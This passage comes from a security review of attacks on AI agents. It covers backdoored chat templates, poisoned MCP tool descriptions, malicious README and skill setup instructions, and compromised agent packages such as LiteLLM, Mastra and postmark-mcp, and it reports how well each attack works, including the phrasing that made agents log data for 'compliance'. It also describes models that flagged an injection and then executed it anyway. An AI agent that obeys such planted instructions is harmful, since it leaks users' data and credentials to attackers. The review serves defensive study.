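Two benchmarks, with 3,868 test runs in total, give better estimates. On AgentDojo, which includes tasks such as banking and travel booking, the triggered backdoor achieved the attacker's goal in 69 per cent of runs with gpt-oss-20b, 61 per cent with Mistral-8B and 19 per cent with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8 per cent.

Attacks on Qwen failed mostly because its reasoning covered only the user's task or ran out of space before it was finished, so its lower rate was not a sign of caution. Whenever an attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority.

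AgentDojo's defence against prompt injection, which marks off text from outside sources, made no measurable difference. The hidden instruction was in the system prompt, which this defence does not cover. On the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, a defence called instructional prevention cut the attack's success rate against Mistral-8B from 83 to 36 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

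People can find this backdoor by reading the template, but few have a reason to open it. Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face, and its automated scans, which look for malware and unsafe file formats, raised no warning. A better check is to extract the template and compare it with the original developer's published version. The researchers released a program that does this. It also flags legitimate changes, such as a company's own safety instructions, so someone still has to read the differences.

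Neither company that was told about the problem promised a fix. Hugging Face replied in June 2025 that the behaviour was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download.

### Tool descriptions

A backdoored template works only if the attacker persuades someone to download a particular copy of a model. A malicious plug-in can influence an agent running on any model, including models hosted by their developers. An MCP server's tool descriptions go into the prompt so that the model can choose among the tools.

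A description can also contain instructions about tools on other servers. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, calls this cross-server tool shadowing. In one of its examples, text from one server makes the agent add a hidden recipient when it uses another server's tools. A parcel-tracking plug-in could use this method to copy the online shop's emails to an outsider, even if the email plug-in was sound and the agent never called the tracking tool.

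Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, tested descriptions that make an agent report its work to the attacker. The attack adds one call to the normal sequence:

Normal run: ⟨t₁, …, tₖ, reply⟩

Poisoned run: ⟨t₁, …, tₖ, t_log, reply⟩

The calls t₁ to tₖ are the ones the task needs, and t_log is a call to a logging tool on the attacker's server. The description includes an instruction for the agent to send this tool the user's request, the name of the last server the agent used, that server's response and the agent's planned reply. In the shop, the server's response could be a customer's whole order record. The attacker can't see any of this data until the agent sends it.

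The most effective descriptions specified when to log and which tool to use, included an official-sounding reason such as compliance, and presented the step as mandatory. With GPT-4o working on GitHub tasks, an instruction that only named the tool and told the agent to use it succeeded in at most 12 per cent of tests, compared with 67 per cent for the best complete version.

Hu and colleagues ran 555 requests on five MCP servers, including those for GitHub and PayPal, with four models. GPT-5 could not produce valid calls for two of the servers, which left 18 working combinations of model and server. In these, the agent made the logging call in 63 to 100 per cent of runs, and when it did, 77 to 96 per cent of the information it passed on was accurate.

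The agents usually still finished their work. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the task completion rate changed by less than seven percentage points, and for GPT-4o on GitHub it stayed at 74.9 per cent. GPT-5 made the logging call in every GitHub run, but its completion rate there fell from 72 to 51 per cent, which an owner might notice. The researchers also saw the logging call in one configuration of Cursor and one of Claude Desktop, both commercial programs.

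Some newer models are much harder to fool, at least with more obvious attacks. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, July 2026) tested 18 models in 11 agent frameworks and in a baseline without a framework. Each agent had access to a legitimate server with tools for files and web requests, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. The researchers tried 45 attacks, most of them in tool descriptions, and ran their own server to record anything the agents sent out.

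The attacks succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the tests that produced a result. The rate was 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 1.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 12.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded only 10 times, but in four of those cases the model identified the attack as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. An alert that relies on the model's own warning might therefore come too late to stop the leak.

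The overall rate counts any call that carried out the attacker's instruction, whether or not it leaked data. The planted secret reached the researchers' server in 255 tests, about 3 per cent of the total. This figure may understate the danger, because many of the other malicious calls went to tools on the attacker's own server. In the experiment these tools only recorded the call, but a real attacker could have kept whatever it contained.

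The choice of framework made little difference. Attacks on eight of the eleven frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent for the baseline without a framework. Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any framework that checks descriptions for malicious instructions. Pydantic AI had a lower rate, 16.6 per cent, because it rejects a new tool that has the same name as an existing one, which happened to block 14 of the attacks. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6 per cent, because its component for executing calls rarely completed outgoing ones.

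The researchers filed five reports with four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's maintainers replied that their library is supposed to pass on a server's information unchanged. Microsoft said its AutoGen framework explicitly treats MCP servers as trusted, an assumption that isn't safe for users who install servers written by strangers.

The very low rates for the newest Claude models may not apply to subtler requests. In the one model that appears in both studies, gpt-oss-120b, the logging call was made in 85 to 95 per cent of Hu and colleagues' runs, but only 38 per cent of Shaikh and Montaruli's attacks succeeded. The tests differ in many ways, and several of the 45 attacks hardly ever work. Still, a request to log one's work for compliance looks more normal than an order to send a file of passwords to a web address. Neither study tested the logging request on the 2026 Claude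 models. Shaikh and Montaruli also based their attacks on published techniques, which may have been in some models' training data, and they did not measure whether the agents completed their ordinary tasks.

A tool's description may not need to contain a suspicious instruction. In *ContextLeak* by Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), the description presents the malicious tool as a standard first step that needs the full context to work correctly. The researchers trained a small model to write such descriptions by trial and error. The model received no reward if a test agent ignored the tool. If the agent used it, the reward increased with how closely the information passed to the tool matched the user's actual context.

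In the main test, with 200 simulated users, agents chose the malicious tool in 92 per cent of cases when the attack aimed to steal the user's request, and passed on the request almost word for word. When the attack aimed to steal the conversation history, they chose the tool in 89 per cent of cases and passed on a fairly close copy. Jia and colleagues report that the attack also worked on agents that used a different model from the one used in training. The attack contains no explicit malicious orders for a model to refuse, though a model could still flag a simple tool's request for the whole conversation as suspicious.

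### Setup instructions

Agents also follow instructions in text that doesn't come from plug-ins. When a developer asks an agent to install a project, the agent usually starts with the README, a file that introduces the project and explains how to set it up. An attacker can publish a project with a malicious README or propose a malicious change to a popular project's documentation.

Kao, Li and colleagues measured this risk in *You Told Me to Do It* (March 2026). They collected 500 README files from GitHub projects in five programming languages and added instructions to send a private file to an outside server. They gave samples of 200 files to Claude Computer Use, an agent that can operate a whole computer, running on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet model. They counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine. In the most effective set-ups, up to 85 per cent of attacks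 succeeded.

Direct commands worked best, and the agent refused more often when instructions sounded optional. The agent often uploaded a file or copied it to another computer, but in a smaller test it emailed the file in only one or two of every seven trials. Kao and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to treat email as risky without applying the same caution to other ways of sending a file.

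The agent uploaded the file in six of seven trials when the instructions were in the README, in all seven when they were on a page one or two links away, and in three of seven when they were four or five links away. These samples are too small to show that a link makes the attack more effective, but they show that the agent will follow one. A reviewer who approves a README would therefore also have to check the pages it links to, which someone else may control and later change.

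The researchers also asked 15 people, mostly students with technical backgrounds, to review three README files each and suggest ways to make them clearer. None of them identified the malicious instructions as a security problem. The task was a fair test of casual reading, but a developer looking for security problems might do better.

Language models did better than people when the researchers asked them directly whether a file was safe. GPT-4o flagged 90 per cent of the files with malicious instructions in the README, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80 per cent, and neither flagged any harmless files. When the instructions were behind a link, the two models flagged only 30 and 10 per cent respectively, probably because the README alone did not contain them. The results are promising for instructions in the file itself, although Kao and colleagues conclude that existing detectors are unreliable.

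The same two models were much less careful when doing the installation. In a simulation with four models, each model made a data-leaking function call in 46 to 79 per cent of trials. A separate safety check before the agent starts may therefore catch instructions that the agent would otherwise follow.

Most of the models in this study date from 2024 and 2025, and the simulation did not test whether data could leave a computer. In a further comparison of four agents, only Claude Computer Use completed the theft. OpenDevin, since renamed OpenHands, found the right file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked the connection.

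### What a model or a reviewer can notice

The attacks differ in what the attacker must control and in who could notice them. The table also includes malicious plug-in code for comparison.

| Location of the backdoor | What the attacker must control | Could the model notice? | Could a code reviewer notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | A copy of the model that the victim downloads | It reads the instruction, but as an order from the operator | Yes, by extracting the template and comparing it with the original |
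| Tool description | A plug-in that the victim installs | Yes, if the request looks suspicious | Only by reading the descriptions as well as the code |
| Setup instructions | A project's documentation or a page it links to | Yes, if the request looks suspicious | Only by reading the documentation and its links |
| Plug-in code | A plug-in that the victim installs | No, if the description and the call look normal | Yes, if the source code is available |

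Reviewing tool descriptions is hard because genuine ones also contain instructions for the agent. Hu and colleagues tried a detector that looks for instructions in text. It flagged 91 per cent of the malicious descriptions but also 86 per cent of the genuine ones. A review of the code alone could miss the attack, since a logging tool that stores whatever it receives is working as expected.

A stronger model can help when the malicious instruction is in its prompt, as Opus 4.8's refusals show. But the model normally sees only a tool's name and description, the information it passes to the tool, and the result that comes back. Jia and colleagues divide the theft of an agent's context into three steps: the agent chooses the tool, the agent passes it private information, and the tool's code sends that information to the attacker. The model could refuse at either of the first two steps, but the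 third happens inside the tool after the call, where the model can't see it.

If the task requires the information, the model has no reason to refuse the earlier steps either. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used coding models to write hidden malicious functions and inserted them into 5,727 real tools. They designed the altered tools to keep doing their advertised jobs, and placed the hidden code where it would run on every call. To steal data, this code copied the information the tool had received for its proper work. Such a tool needs no malicious description, and its result can look completely normal.

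An agent that can open files could inspect a plug-in's source code before using it, but it would have the same limits as a human code reviewer. If the plug-in runs on somebody else's server, its source code may not be available to inspect.

A careful model can still reduce the loss by giving each tool only what it needs, because a tool usually can't see the conversation unless the model passes it on. This doesn't protect files the tool can open itself, including saved keys, or information the tool needs for its work. The shop's email plug-in, for example, can't send a message without the customer's address and the text.

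## Case reports of poisoned agent framework releases

In 2026 attackers published malicious releases of three widely used packages for building agents: LiteLLM in March, Mastra in June and Microsoft's agent-framework in November. The attackers had found a way to publish in the usual registry under each package's real name. Their code ran on the computers of people who installed the package and did not use a language model.

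Maintainers, package registries and security companies have described these attacks, and their accounts disagree on several points, including how long the malicious releases were available. Maintainers know how they make their own releases, and registries have the download records and removal times. Security companies often publish the most detailed analysis of the malware, but they also sell protection against it.

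### LiteLLM: publishing keys stolen through a security scanner

LiteLLM, which connects agents to many model providers, is normally installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report*. Many people install it without choosing to, because another package depends on it.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), trace the attack to Trivy, an open-source security scanner in their build pipeline. The pipeline did not pin Trivy to a known version, so it ran a copy that attackers had already compromised. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM, so the scanner could read them even though it didn't need them. Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding and brought in Google's Mandiant security team to confirm the source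 of the attack.

The attackers uploaded LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to PyPI on 24 March, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC, without changing LiteLLM's source code. In version 1.82.7, they put malicious code in LiteLLM's proxy, a server through which an organisation can route all its agents' requests to models. The malicious code ran only when a program loaded the proxy, so developers who used only the rest of the library were safe. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that version 1.82.8 also had malicious code in the proxy, as well as a startup file that ran much more often.

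### How the startup file worked

The startup file was a .pth file. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files in site-packages, the folder where it keeps installed packages. Their main purpose is to list other folders that contain code, but Python also executes any line in them that begins with an import command.

An attacker who can place such a file in a package therefore doesn't need anyone to use the package. A test, a code formatter or the online shop's support agent would run the malicious code just by starting Python in the same environment. The code would run again at every later start until someone removed the file.

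The malicious code would normally run the next time Python starts after installation, because the installer is itself a Python program that has already started when it copies the file into place. In a build pipeline, which often runs one Python command after another, that may be only seconds later. PyPI and FutureSearch, the AI research company that discovered the attack, both describe the malware less precisely, as running during installation.

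Once running, the code searched the machine for passwords and keys. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) lists SSH keys, which give access to other computers, along with cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, command histories and cryptocurrency wallet files. The code also queried the internal service that issues temporary credentials to programs on a cloud machine. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that resembled one of LiteLLM's.

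The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system that runs software across a group of computers. On machines with access to Kubernetes, it read all the secrets stored for the group, then tried to install a lasting backdoor on each of the group's computers.

### A bug that crashed a machine

An engineer at FutureSearch noticed the attack because of a mistake in the malware. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data, but each new process also read the startup file and launched another. The number of processes grew exponentially until the machine crashed.

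The engineer had installed LiteLLM indirectly, as a dependency of an MCP plug-in running in the code editor Cursor. The engineer used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help find the cause, and FutureSearch reported the release to PyPI and the maintainers. FutureSearch also found that LiteLLM's GitHub page had no matching tag, the label that marks a release's source code.

Someone tried to slow the warning on GitHub, where, according to FutureSearch, the owner's account closed the public discussion and hundreds of bots filled it with irrelevant messages. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's account as well. Its follow-up, *LiteLLM Hack*, cites an analysis in which 76 per cent of these bot accounts also appeared in an earlier effort to bury reports about Trivy.

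### How long the releases were available

The three main accounts differ by a wide margin.

| Account | Time online | Downloads of the malicious releases |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | No figure |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 |

FutureSearch says the quarantine, when PyPI blocked further downloads, began at 11:25 UTC. But according to PyPI, the first user report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, which is 11:58 at the earliest. PyPI imposed the quarantine 1 hour 12 minutes after that, so no earlier than 13:10. PyPI received the reports and imposed the quarantine itself, so its times are the best evidence available.

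The download counts also fit the longer period. Over 2 hours 32 minutes, 119,000 downloads come to about 780 a minute, a little under half of LiteLLM's normal rate for all versions. Over 46 minutes, they would average nearly 2,600 a minute, well above that normal rate. FutureSearch's figure, taken from PyPI's public download logs, is probably accurate for the 46 minutes it covers, but it would leave out most of the attack if the longer period is right.

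LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the malicious versions. Its team had worked with PyPI to delete those versions by 16:00.

### Why so many other packages let the releases in

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that listed LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88 per cent) would have accepted at least one of the malicious versions.

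Most packages that depended on LiteLLM (1,388) set only a minimum version, such as "1.80 or later", which accepts every future release, including a malicious one. Another 283 set no limit, and 383 set an upper limit too high to exclude the bad versions. Only 209 pinned LiteLLM to a safe version, and 74 set an upper limit low enough to protect them.

A developer whose project accepts any version of a package can still be safe by using a lock file, which records the exact versions that worked last time. The installer then fetches those versions and ignores newer ones. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest release, although 88 per cent of dependent packages permitted it. Lock files probably explain much of the difference, but the first figure is a share of installations and the second is a share of packages.

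A lock file protects only the developer who uses it. If that developer publishes a library, people who install it get whatever LiteLLM version the library's published version requirements allow. FutureSearch counted only packages that depend on LiteLLM directly, not the packages that depend on those. Its count also measures only exposure, since a package that allowed the bad versions may have had no new users that day.

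The compromised PyPI packages did not affect people who used LiteLLM's hosted service, installed it from source code, or ran its official Docker image (a ready-to-run bundle of a program and the other software it needs). LiteLLM says the official image pins its dependencies and did not rely on the compromised packages. Anyone who built their own image that day with an unpinned LiteLLM lacked this protection.

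### What is known of the harm

Download counts are a poor estimate of the number of victims. One build pipeline may download the same package many times a day, and automated services download packages to copy or scan them. Version 1.82.7, which accounted for 14,532 of FutureSearch's 46,996 downloads, did nothing unless a program loaded the proxy. But a single download could also end up in an image that later ran on many machines.

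FutureSearch reports minimal damage to itself and no leak of its users' data. LiteLLM advised others to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen and replace it.

The attack on LiteLLM resulted from stolen credentials. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers use tokens stolen from one group of developers to poison another group's packages. PyPI also traces a similar attack on telnyx, another popular Python package, to the same compromise of Trivy. The malicious telnyx releases stayed online for 3 hours 42 minutes.

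### Mastra: a clean dependency that changed overnight

Mastra is an open-source framework for building agents in TypeScript. Its many npm packages together receive more than 28 million downloads a month, according to Wiz's *Mastra packages trojanized with malicious dependency*. One installation can fetch several of these packages, so the number of users is much smaller.

The attackers gained access by deceiving a maintainer, according to Mastra's incident report, which the security company Penligent summarises in *Mastra npm Supply Chain Attack, What easy-day-js Did and How to Respond*. The maintainer, a current employee, received a message from a LinkedIn account that attackers had taken over. During a call that followed, the employee clicked a suspicious link, and the attackers obtained a token for publishing Mastra's packages.

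Mastra required its maintainers to use multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity in addition to a password, but its package settings let anyone with a publishing token skip it. An early report, Snyk's *A forgotten contributor account compromised the entire mastra npm package scope* (2026), attributed the compromise to a former contributor's account. Mastra's version is more credible on this point because the company knows who works for it.

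The attackers barely changed Mastra's own code. On 16 June they published a package called easy-day-js, an imitation of the popular date library dayjs. The first version, 1.11.21, contained only code copied from dayjs. At 01:01 UTC the next day, they published version 1.11.22, which added a malicious install script. About twenty minutes later, they began releasing new versions of Mastra's packages that listed easy-day-js as a dependency.

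The new Mastra packages required version 1.11.21 of a dependency "or any compatible later version". A reviewer who looked up 1.11.21 would have found harmless code, but npm installed the newest matching version, which was malicious.

Because the attack used an install script, it began as soon as npm installed the package, even if the developer never started an agent or loaded Mastra. OSV's *MAL-2026-5996* (2026), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, shows that the code of Mastra's browser plug-in never used the easy-day-js dependency in the poisoned release.

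### Remote control of the installer's computer

According to Microsoft (2026), the install script downloaded a larger program from the attackers' server and ran it as a hidden background process. The program was set to restart whenever the user logged in, on Windows, macOS and Linux, under names that resembled ordinary developer tools, so uninstalling Mastra did not remove it.

The program collected the computer's name, its installed applications and running processes, and the browsing history from Chrome, Edge and Brave. It also checked the browsers for 166 cryptocurrency wallet extensions. According to Penligent, two security companies that analysed the program found that it listed the wallets but did not copy their contents. Microsoft mentions "automated credential theft", but the items it lists for this stage include no passwords or keys.

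The Mastra attack was no milder than the one on LiteLLM. Its program regularly checked the attackers' server for instructions and could run any code it received, so the attackers could examine a machine before deciding what to take from it. On some Windows machines, they also installed another backdoor and gave themselves the highest level of access to the system. Microsoft observed this stage directly, which makes it the clearest evidence of harm to users in any of the three cases, but Microsoft does not report how many machines were affected.

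### Finding the attack and removing the packages

Microsoft noticed that someone using an anonymous email service had published the poisoned version of the main Mastra package to npm by hand. Mastra's automated build pipeline had published all the earlier versions. The poisoned version's only change was the added dependency, with no corresponding change in the source code.

According to Penligent's summary of Mastra's account, the attacker used the stolen token to publish packages between 18:12 and 18:37 Pacific time on 16 June (17 June in UTC). Mastra learned of the attack at about 20:45. It withdrew 59 packages, temporarily lost access to some of the others, and regained it at about 22:15. By 23:57 it had withdrawn 110 releases and marked as unsafe another six that it could not withdraw, so some malicious releases were available for more than five hours.

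The number of poisoned packages also varies by source. Mastra counted 116 published with the stolen token, and Wiz gives the same number. Microsoft reports more than 140, and the security company JFrog counted 143 plus easy-day-js itself. Penligent attributes the differences to when each group looked and what it counted. Whatever the total, a user checking whether a particular machine is safe needs to find out which versions it installed.

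### The attribution to North Korea

On 19 June, Microsoft attributed the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that mainly targets the financial sector and steals cryptocurrency. Microsoft also attributes the compromise of axios, a widely used JavaScript library, to this group.

Microsoft bases its attribution on the servers the attackers used and on what they did after gaining access. It had seen the same later-stage Windows backdoor in the group's previous campaigns. Mastra's account is consistent with this, since Sapphire Sleet often approaches people on LinkedIn and uses fraudulent meeting links. The program's targeting of cryptocurrency wallets also fits. These similarities add only modest support, because ordinary criminals use the same methods and want the same wallets. The attribution to North Korea therefore depends mostly on Microsoft's knowledge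 of the group's earlier tools and servers, which outsiders can only partly check.

### Microsoft's agent-framework: a thief disguised as telemetry

Five months after Microsoft investigated the Mastra attack, malicious releases of its own framework appeared on PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), written for the security company Wiz, gives the main technical account. Version 1.26.1 of the agent-framework package appeared at 20:35 UTC on 17 November, and version 1.26.2 followed 33 minutes later. Both were gone by about 21:30.

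Like the attack on LiteLLM, this one used a startup file, so the code ran whenever Python started in the affected environment. The attackers gave their files and functions names that suggested telemetry, the routine diagnostic data that many programs send to their makers. An administrator who saw the file name or the outgoing connection could easily have mistaken either for a normal part of Microsoft's software.

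The attackers also avoided the mistake that had exposed the LiteLLM malware. Their code set a marker in the computer's environment when it started. Any further Python process it launched would detect the marker and not run the code again, so the machine did not fill up with copies. It is not known whether the attackers learned this from the earlier attack.

In version 1.26.2, the attackers restored the file they had altered in 1.26.1 and moved the malicious code to new files with different names, so a search for the file names from 1.26.1 would miss it.

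The code mainly targeted access to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. It collected environment variables whose names suggested they held passwords or keys, including keys for OpenAI models, and tried to read the same kind of variables from up to 300 other running processes. It copied up to 60 credential files, or 80 in version 1.26.2. It also requested temporary Azure tokens for 12 services, such as file storage and the vault where companies keep their secrets.

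Version 1.26.2 extended this to GitHub's build pipelines. Some pipelines store no cloud password and instead request a short-lived token on each run, which the cloud service accepts as proof of identity. The malicious code also requested such tokens, so a company that had removed all stored passwords from its pipeline could still have given the attackers brief access to its Azure account.

### At most 50 transmissions

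The attackers sent the stolen data to a public website that developers use to inspect web requests. They used its free service, which records at most 100 requests per address and deletes the address after seven days. Read confirmed that it had captured at most 50. The malware sent data nowhere else and did not retry failed transmissions.

This is an unusually firm upper limit on the harm, but the 50 transmissions may have come from fewer than 50 victims. The code ran each time Python started, so one machine could have sent several, and some could have come from researchers testing the malware. However, a single transmission might contain working keys to a company's cloud account and build pipeline.

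The package's low download volume partly explains the small number. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, agent-framework would have had roughly 220 downloads in the 55 minutes before both releases disappeared, and some of those would have been for older versions. LiteLLM's malicious releases had more than 500 times as many downloads.

### No confirmed cause

It is unclear who first noticed the November releases. Read lists several signs that they had not gone through Microsoft's normal process. The source repository contained neither a tag for version 1.26.1 nor the malicious code. Microsoft normally publishes each version in two formats, together with a matching version of the framework's core package. Version 1.26.1 came in only one format and still relied on the core package from the previous release.

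These signs suggest a direct upload to PyPI, but they do not show how the attackers got upload access. Attackers had compromised another Microsoft package, durabletask, earlier in the year after stealing its PyPI token. Read found no link between the two incidents.

In a statement of 25 November, Microsoft (2026) confirmed that someone had uploaded both versions without authorisation. It had also taken the framework's GitHub repository offline, which it called a necessary precaution, and gave no date for its return. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that, according to Microsoft, the attack had not affected the framework's other Python packages or its version for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform. Microsoft does not appear to have stated a cause.

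### Theft from the machine, not from the agent's tasks

The malicious releases collected information when someone installed the software, started Python or loaded a module. None of the accounts describes code that copied a customer's message, a tool result or an agent's memory as the agent worked. If the online shop had installed one of the Python releases, the attackers would have taken the credentials for its database and mailbox, and the support agent would have kept answering customers as usual.

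In the LiteLLM case, the attackers put code in the proxy, through which all of an organisation's prompts and model replies can pass. They could have copied every conversation, including customer records, but they searched for keys and passwords instead.

A likely reason is that these releases were available only briefly. Code that searches the machine immediately can succeed within minutes, but code that copies an agent's work collects nothing until someone gives the agent a task. Many of the affected machines may also never have run an agent. Build pipelines install agent packages to test them, and these pipelines often hold cloud and publishing credentials that are more useful to a thief than a few conversations.

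A stolen database key can still expose every customer's record, but stealing a key leaves different evidence from stealing the records directly. Someone monitoring only the agent's tool calls would have seen nothing unusual in any of these attacks.

The cases are good evidence that attackers can take over the publishing of real agent software and reach many machines within hours. The same publishing access would have let the attackers use a framework to steal data task by task, but the cases don't show that anyone has done this.

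### Attacks that nobody notices

Case reports exist only for attacks that somebody noticed, and these were relatively easy to notice. The LiteLLM malware crashed computers, and the Mastra attackers changed more than a hundred packages in under half an hour. All three groups published releases that did not match the public source code, so comparing the two was enough to raise suspicion.

A more patient attacker could avoid these signs. If they gained a maintainer's trust and added a backdoor to the source code itself, the normal build pipeline would produce a release with a matching tag. If the backdoor copied only certain tool results and sent them to a service the agent already used, no crash or unfamiliar connection would reveal it. Attackers may therefore appear to prefer theft at launch partly because those thefts are easier to discover.

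Popularity also affects which backdoors are discovered. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, about one for every 9,000 downloads, even though the malware could crash a machine. A little-known plug-in with a few hundred users might never produce a report. Automated monitoring partly compensates for this. Microsoft's systems recorded the malicious version of easy-day-js six minutes after it was published, and the agent-framework releases disappeared within an hour even though their code lacked the bug that caused crashes in the LiteLLM case. But such systems look for known warning signs, such as new install scripts and unusual publishers.

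These three are only a sample of the attacks on agent software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-607* (2026) records malicious releases of pantheon-agents, a Python package, on 8 June. The attackers again used stolen publishing credentials. When a program loaded the package, their code collected more credentials and tried to spread. The attack was part of a larger campaign against open-source software, which suggests that at least some attackers choose agent packages just because they can get into them.

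Case reports are not enough to calculate how likely a given release is to contain a backdoor, because they omit undiscovered cases. They also don't show that theft during an agent's normal work is rare, and the email plug-in postmark-mcp stole data that way.

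## Case reports of plug-ins that worked and stole data

The plug-in postmark-mcp let an agent send email through Postmark, a commercial email delivery service. It sent the emails correctly, but from version 1.0.16, released in September 2025, it also sent a copy of every message to an outsider.

### One added line

Postmark had published an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. A developer outside the company copied the official code and uploaded it to npm under the same name. Koi, the security company that discovered the backdoor, reports that the copy worked properly for fifteen versions. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that blind-copied (BCC) each outgoing email to an extra address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version.

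According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September, so the clean phase lasted about two days. That does not fit well with Koi's account, which presents the clean versions as a period in which developers came to rely on the tool and warns that a plug-in can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Hardly anyone can have tested the clean versions for long. Users more likely trusted the plug-in's name, which was Postmark's, and its developer, who maintained 31 other packages and, according to Koi, used a real name.

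Koi speculates that a legitimate developer may have run into money trouble or changed their mind. Two days is a short time for either, so a theft planned from the start seems more likely. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but existing ones would keep copying emails until their users removed the plug-in.

### Why everyone saw a successful send

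Suppose the online shop had installed postmark-mcp for its support agent. The model writes the email about the late parcel and calls the sending tool with the customer's address, a subject line and the text. The plug-in turns these into a request to Postmark and attaches the shop's key. The malicious line runs after the model has made its call, so the agent's record of the call lists the customer as the only recipient.

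Postmark receives a valid request from the shop's account. Many companies archive their mail with blind copies, so Postmark has no reason to reject a message for having an extra recipient. It sends the email to both addresses and reports success to the plug-in, which passes the result to the model, and the model reports to the shop that the email was sent. The shop's customer can't see the extra address because mail programs hide blind-copy recipients. Even a strict limit on the plug-in's network connections would not have prevented the theft, since the copy left through Postmark's own service.

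The extra recipient could still appear in the mail service's logs, which Koi and Postmark advised users to check. Comparing those logs with the agent's record of its calls could have exposed the backdoor after one email.

### How many emails the plug-in copied

Koi estimated that the plug-in copied between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent of them were in active use, and took this to mean 300 organisations sending 10 to 50 emails a day each:

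1,500 × 0.20 × 10 = 3,000

1,500 × 0.20 × 50 = 15,000

Only the download figure is a measurement, and Koi calls the result a guess. Koi's weekly figure is close to the total of 1,643 downloads that The Hacker News reports, so nearly all the downloads must have come in a single week rather than from a steady stream of new users.

The total of 1,643 downloads is still consistent with Koi's estimate, because 20 per cent of it is about 330 organisations. The estimate's weak point is the assumption that 20 per cent of downloads were in use. As with LiteLLM, downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Here they also include copies of the clean versions, and the developer released sixteen versions within about two days, which would have given automated scanners many versions to download. If only 2 per cent of the downloads were in use, there would have been about 33 organisations and 330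 to 1,640 copied emails a day. The 2 per cent is as arbitrary as Koi's figure, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the percentage chosen.

The malicious version was public for about eight days before Koi's report, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates to 25 September. Koi's daily rate would give 24,000 to 120,000 copied emails over that time, and the 2 per cent assumption would give roughly 2,600 to 13,000. Both ranges assume that every user had the malicious version from the first day, and neither includes emails copied after the report from users who had not heard about it.

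Postmark could probably settle the question by counting the messages its service sent to the attacker's address. Its public statement doesn't include a count, and neither company names a victim. How the plug-in stole email is well established, but the theft could have affected anywhere from a handful of mailboxes to several hundred. Even a few could matter, because password resets and invoices are often sent by email.

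### Skills that changed after they were listed

By February 2026, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills on ClawHub while tracking a campaign called ClawHavoc. That summer, an attacker used a more patient method on skills.sh, a skill registry run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the attack day by day.

The attacker targeted users of Paperclip, a popular open-source AI tool that comes with its own skills. On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name close to Paperclip's and uploaded a full copy of the project. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals. The attacker added malicious code to the copied application on 6 July and to the skills on 11 July. By then the skills had reached eighth place on the skills.sh list of trending skills.

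Zenity Labs classifies this as a "time of check to time of use" problem, a long-known weakness in which something changes between its inspection and its use. Anyone who inspected the skills on 5 July would have correctly judged them safe. When the contents later changed, the listing kept its name and install count.

The attacker also exploited the way agents load skills in stages. Each skill's main file described a genuine task, and the malicious command was in a separate setup guide, so a reviewer who read only one skill's main file would have found nothing wrong. The agent was supposed to open the guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. Several skills directed the agent to another skill, which referred it to the guide.

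The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip and steered agents away from the genuine package. An agent that followed the guide would download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. The next steps installed and started Paperclip, so the user would see the requested installation completed. The downloaded program searched up to 127 locations on a Mac or Linux computer, and 108 on Windows, for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and the settings of AI coding tools. It sent what it found to an address that looked like a feedback service.

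Zenity Labs ran the skills in a test environment and saw the attacker's server supply the program and the program collect credentials, which is good evidence that the attack worked. The program took what was stored on the machine but, unlike postmark-mcp, did not copy the contents of later tasks. But the agent started the theft as one step of a job its user had given it.

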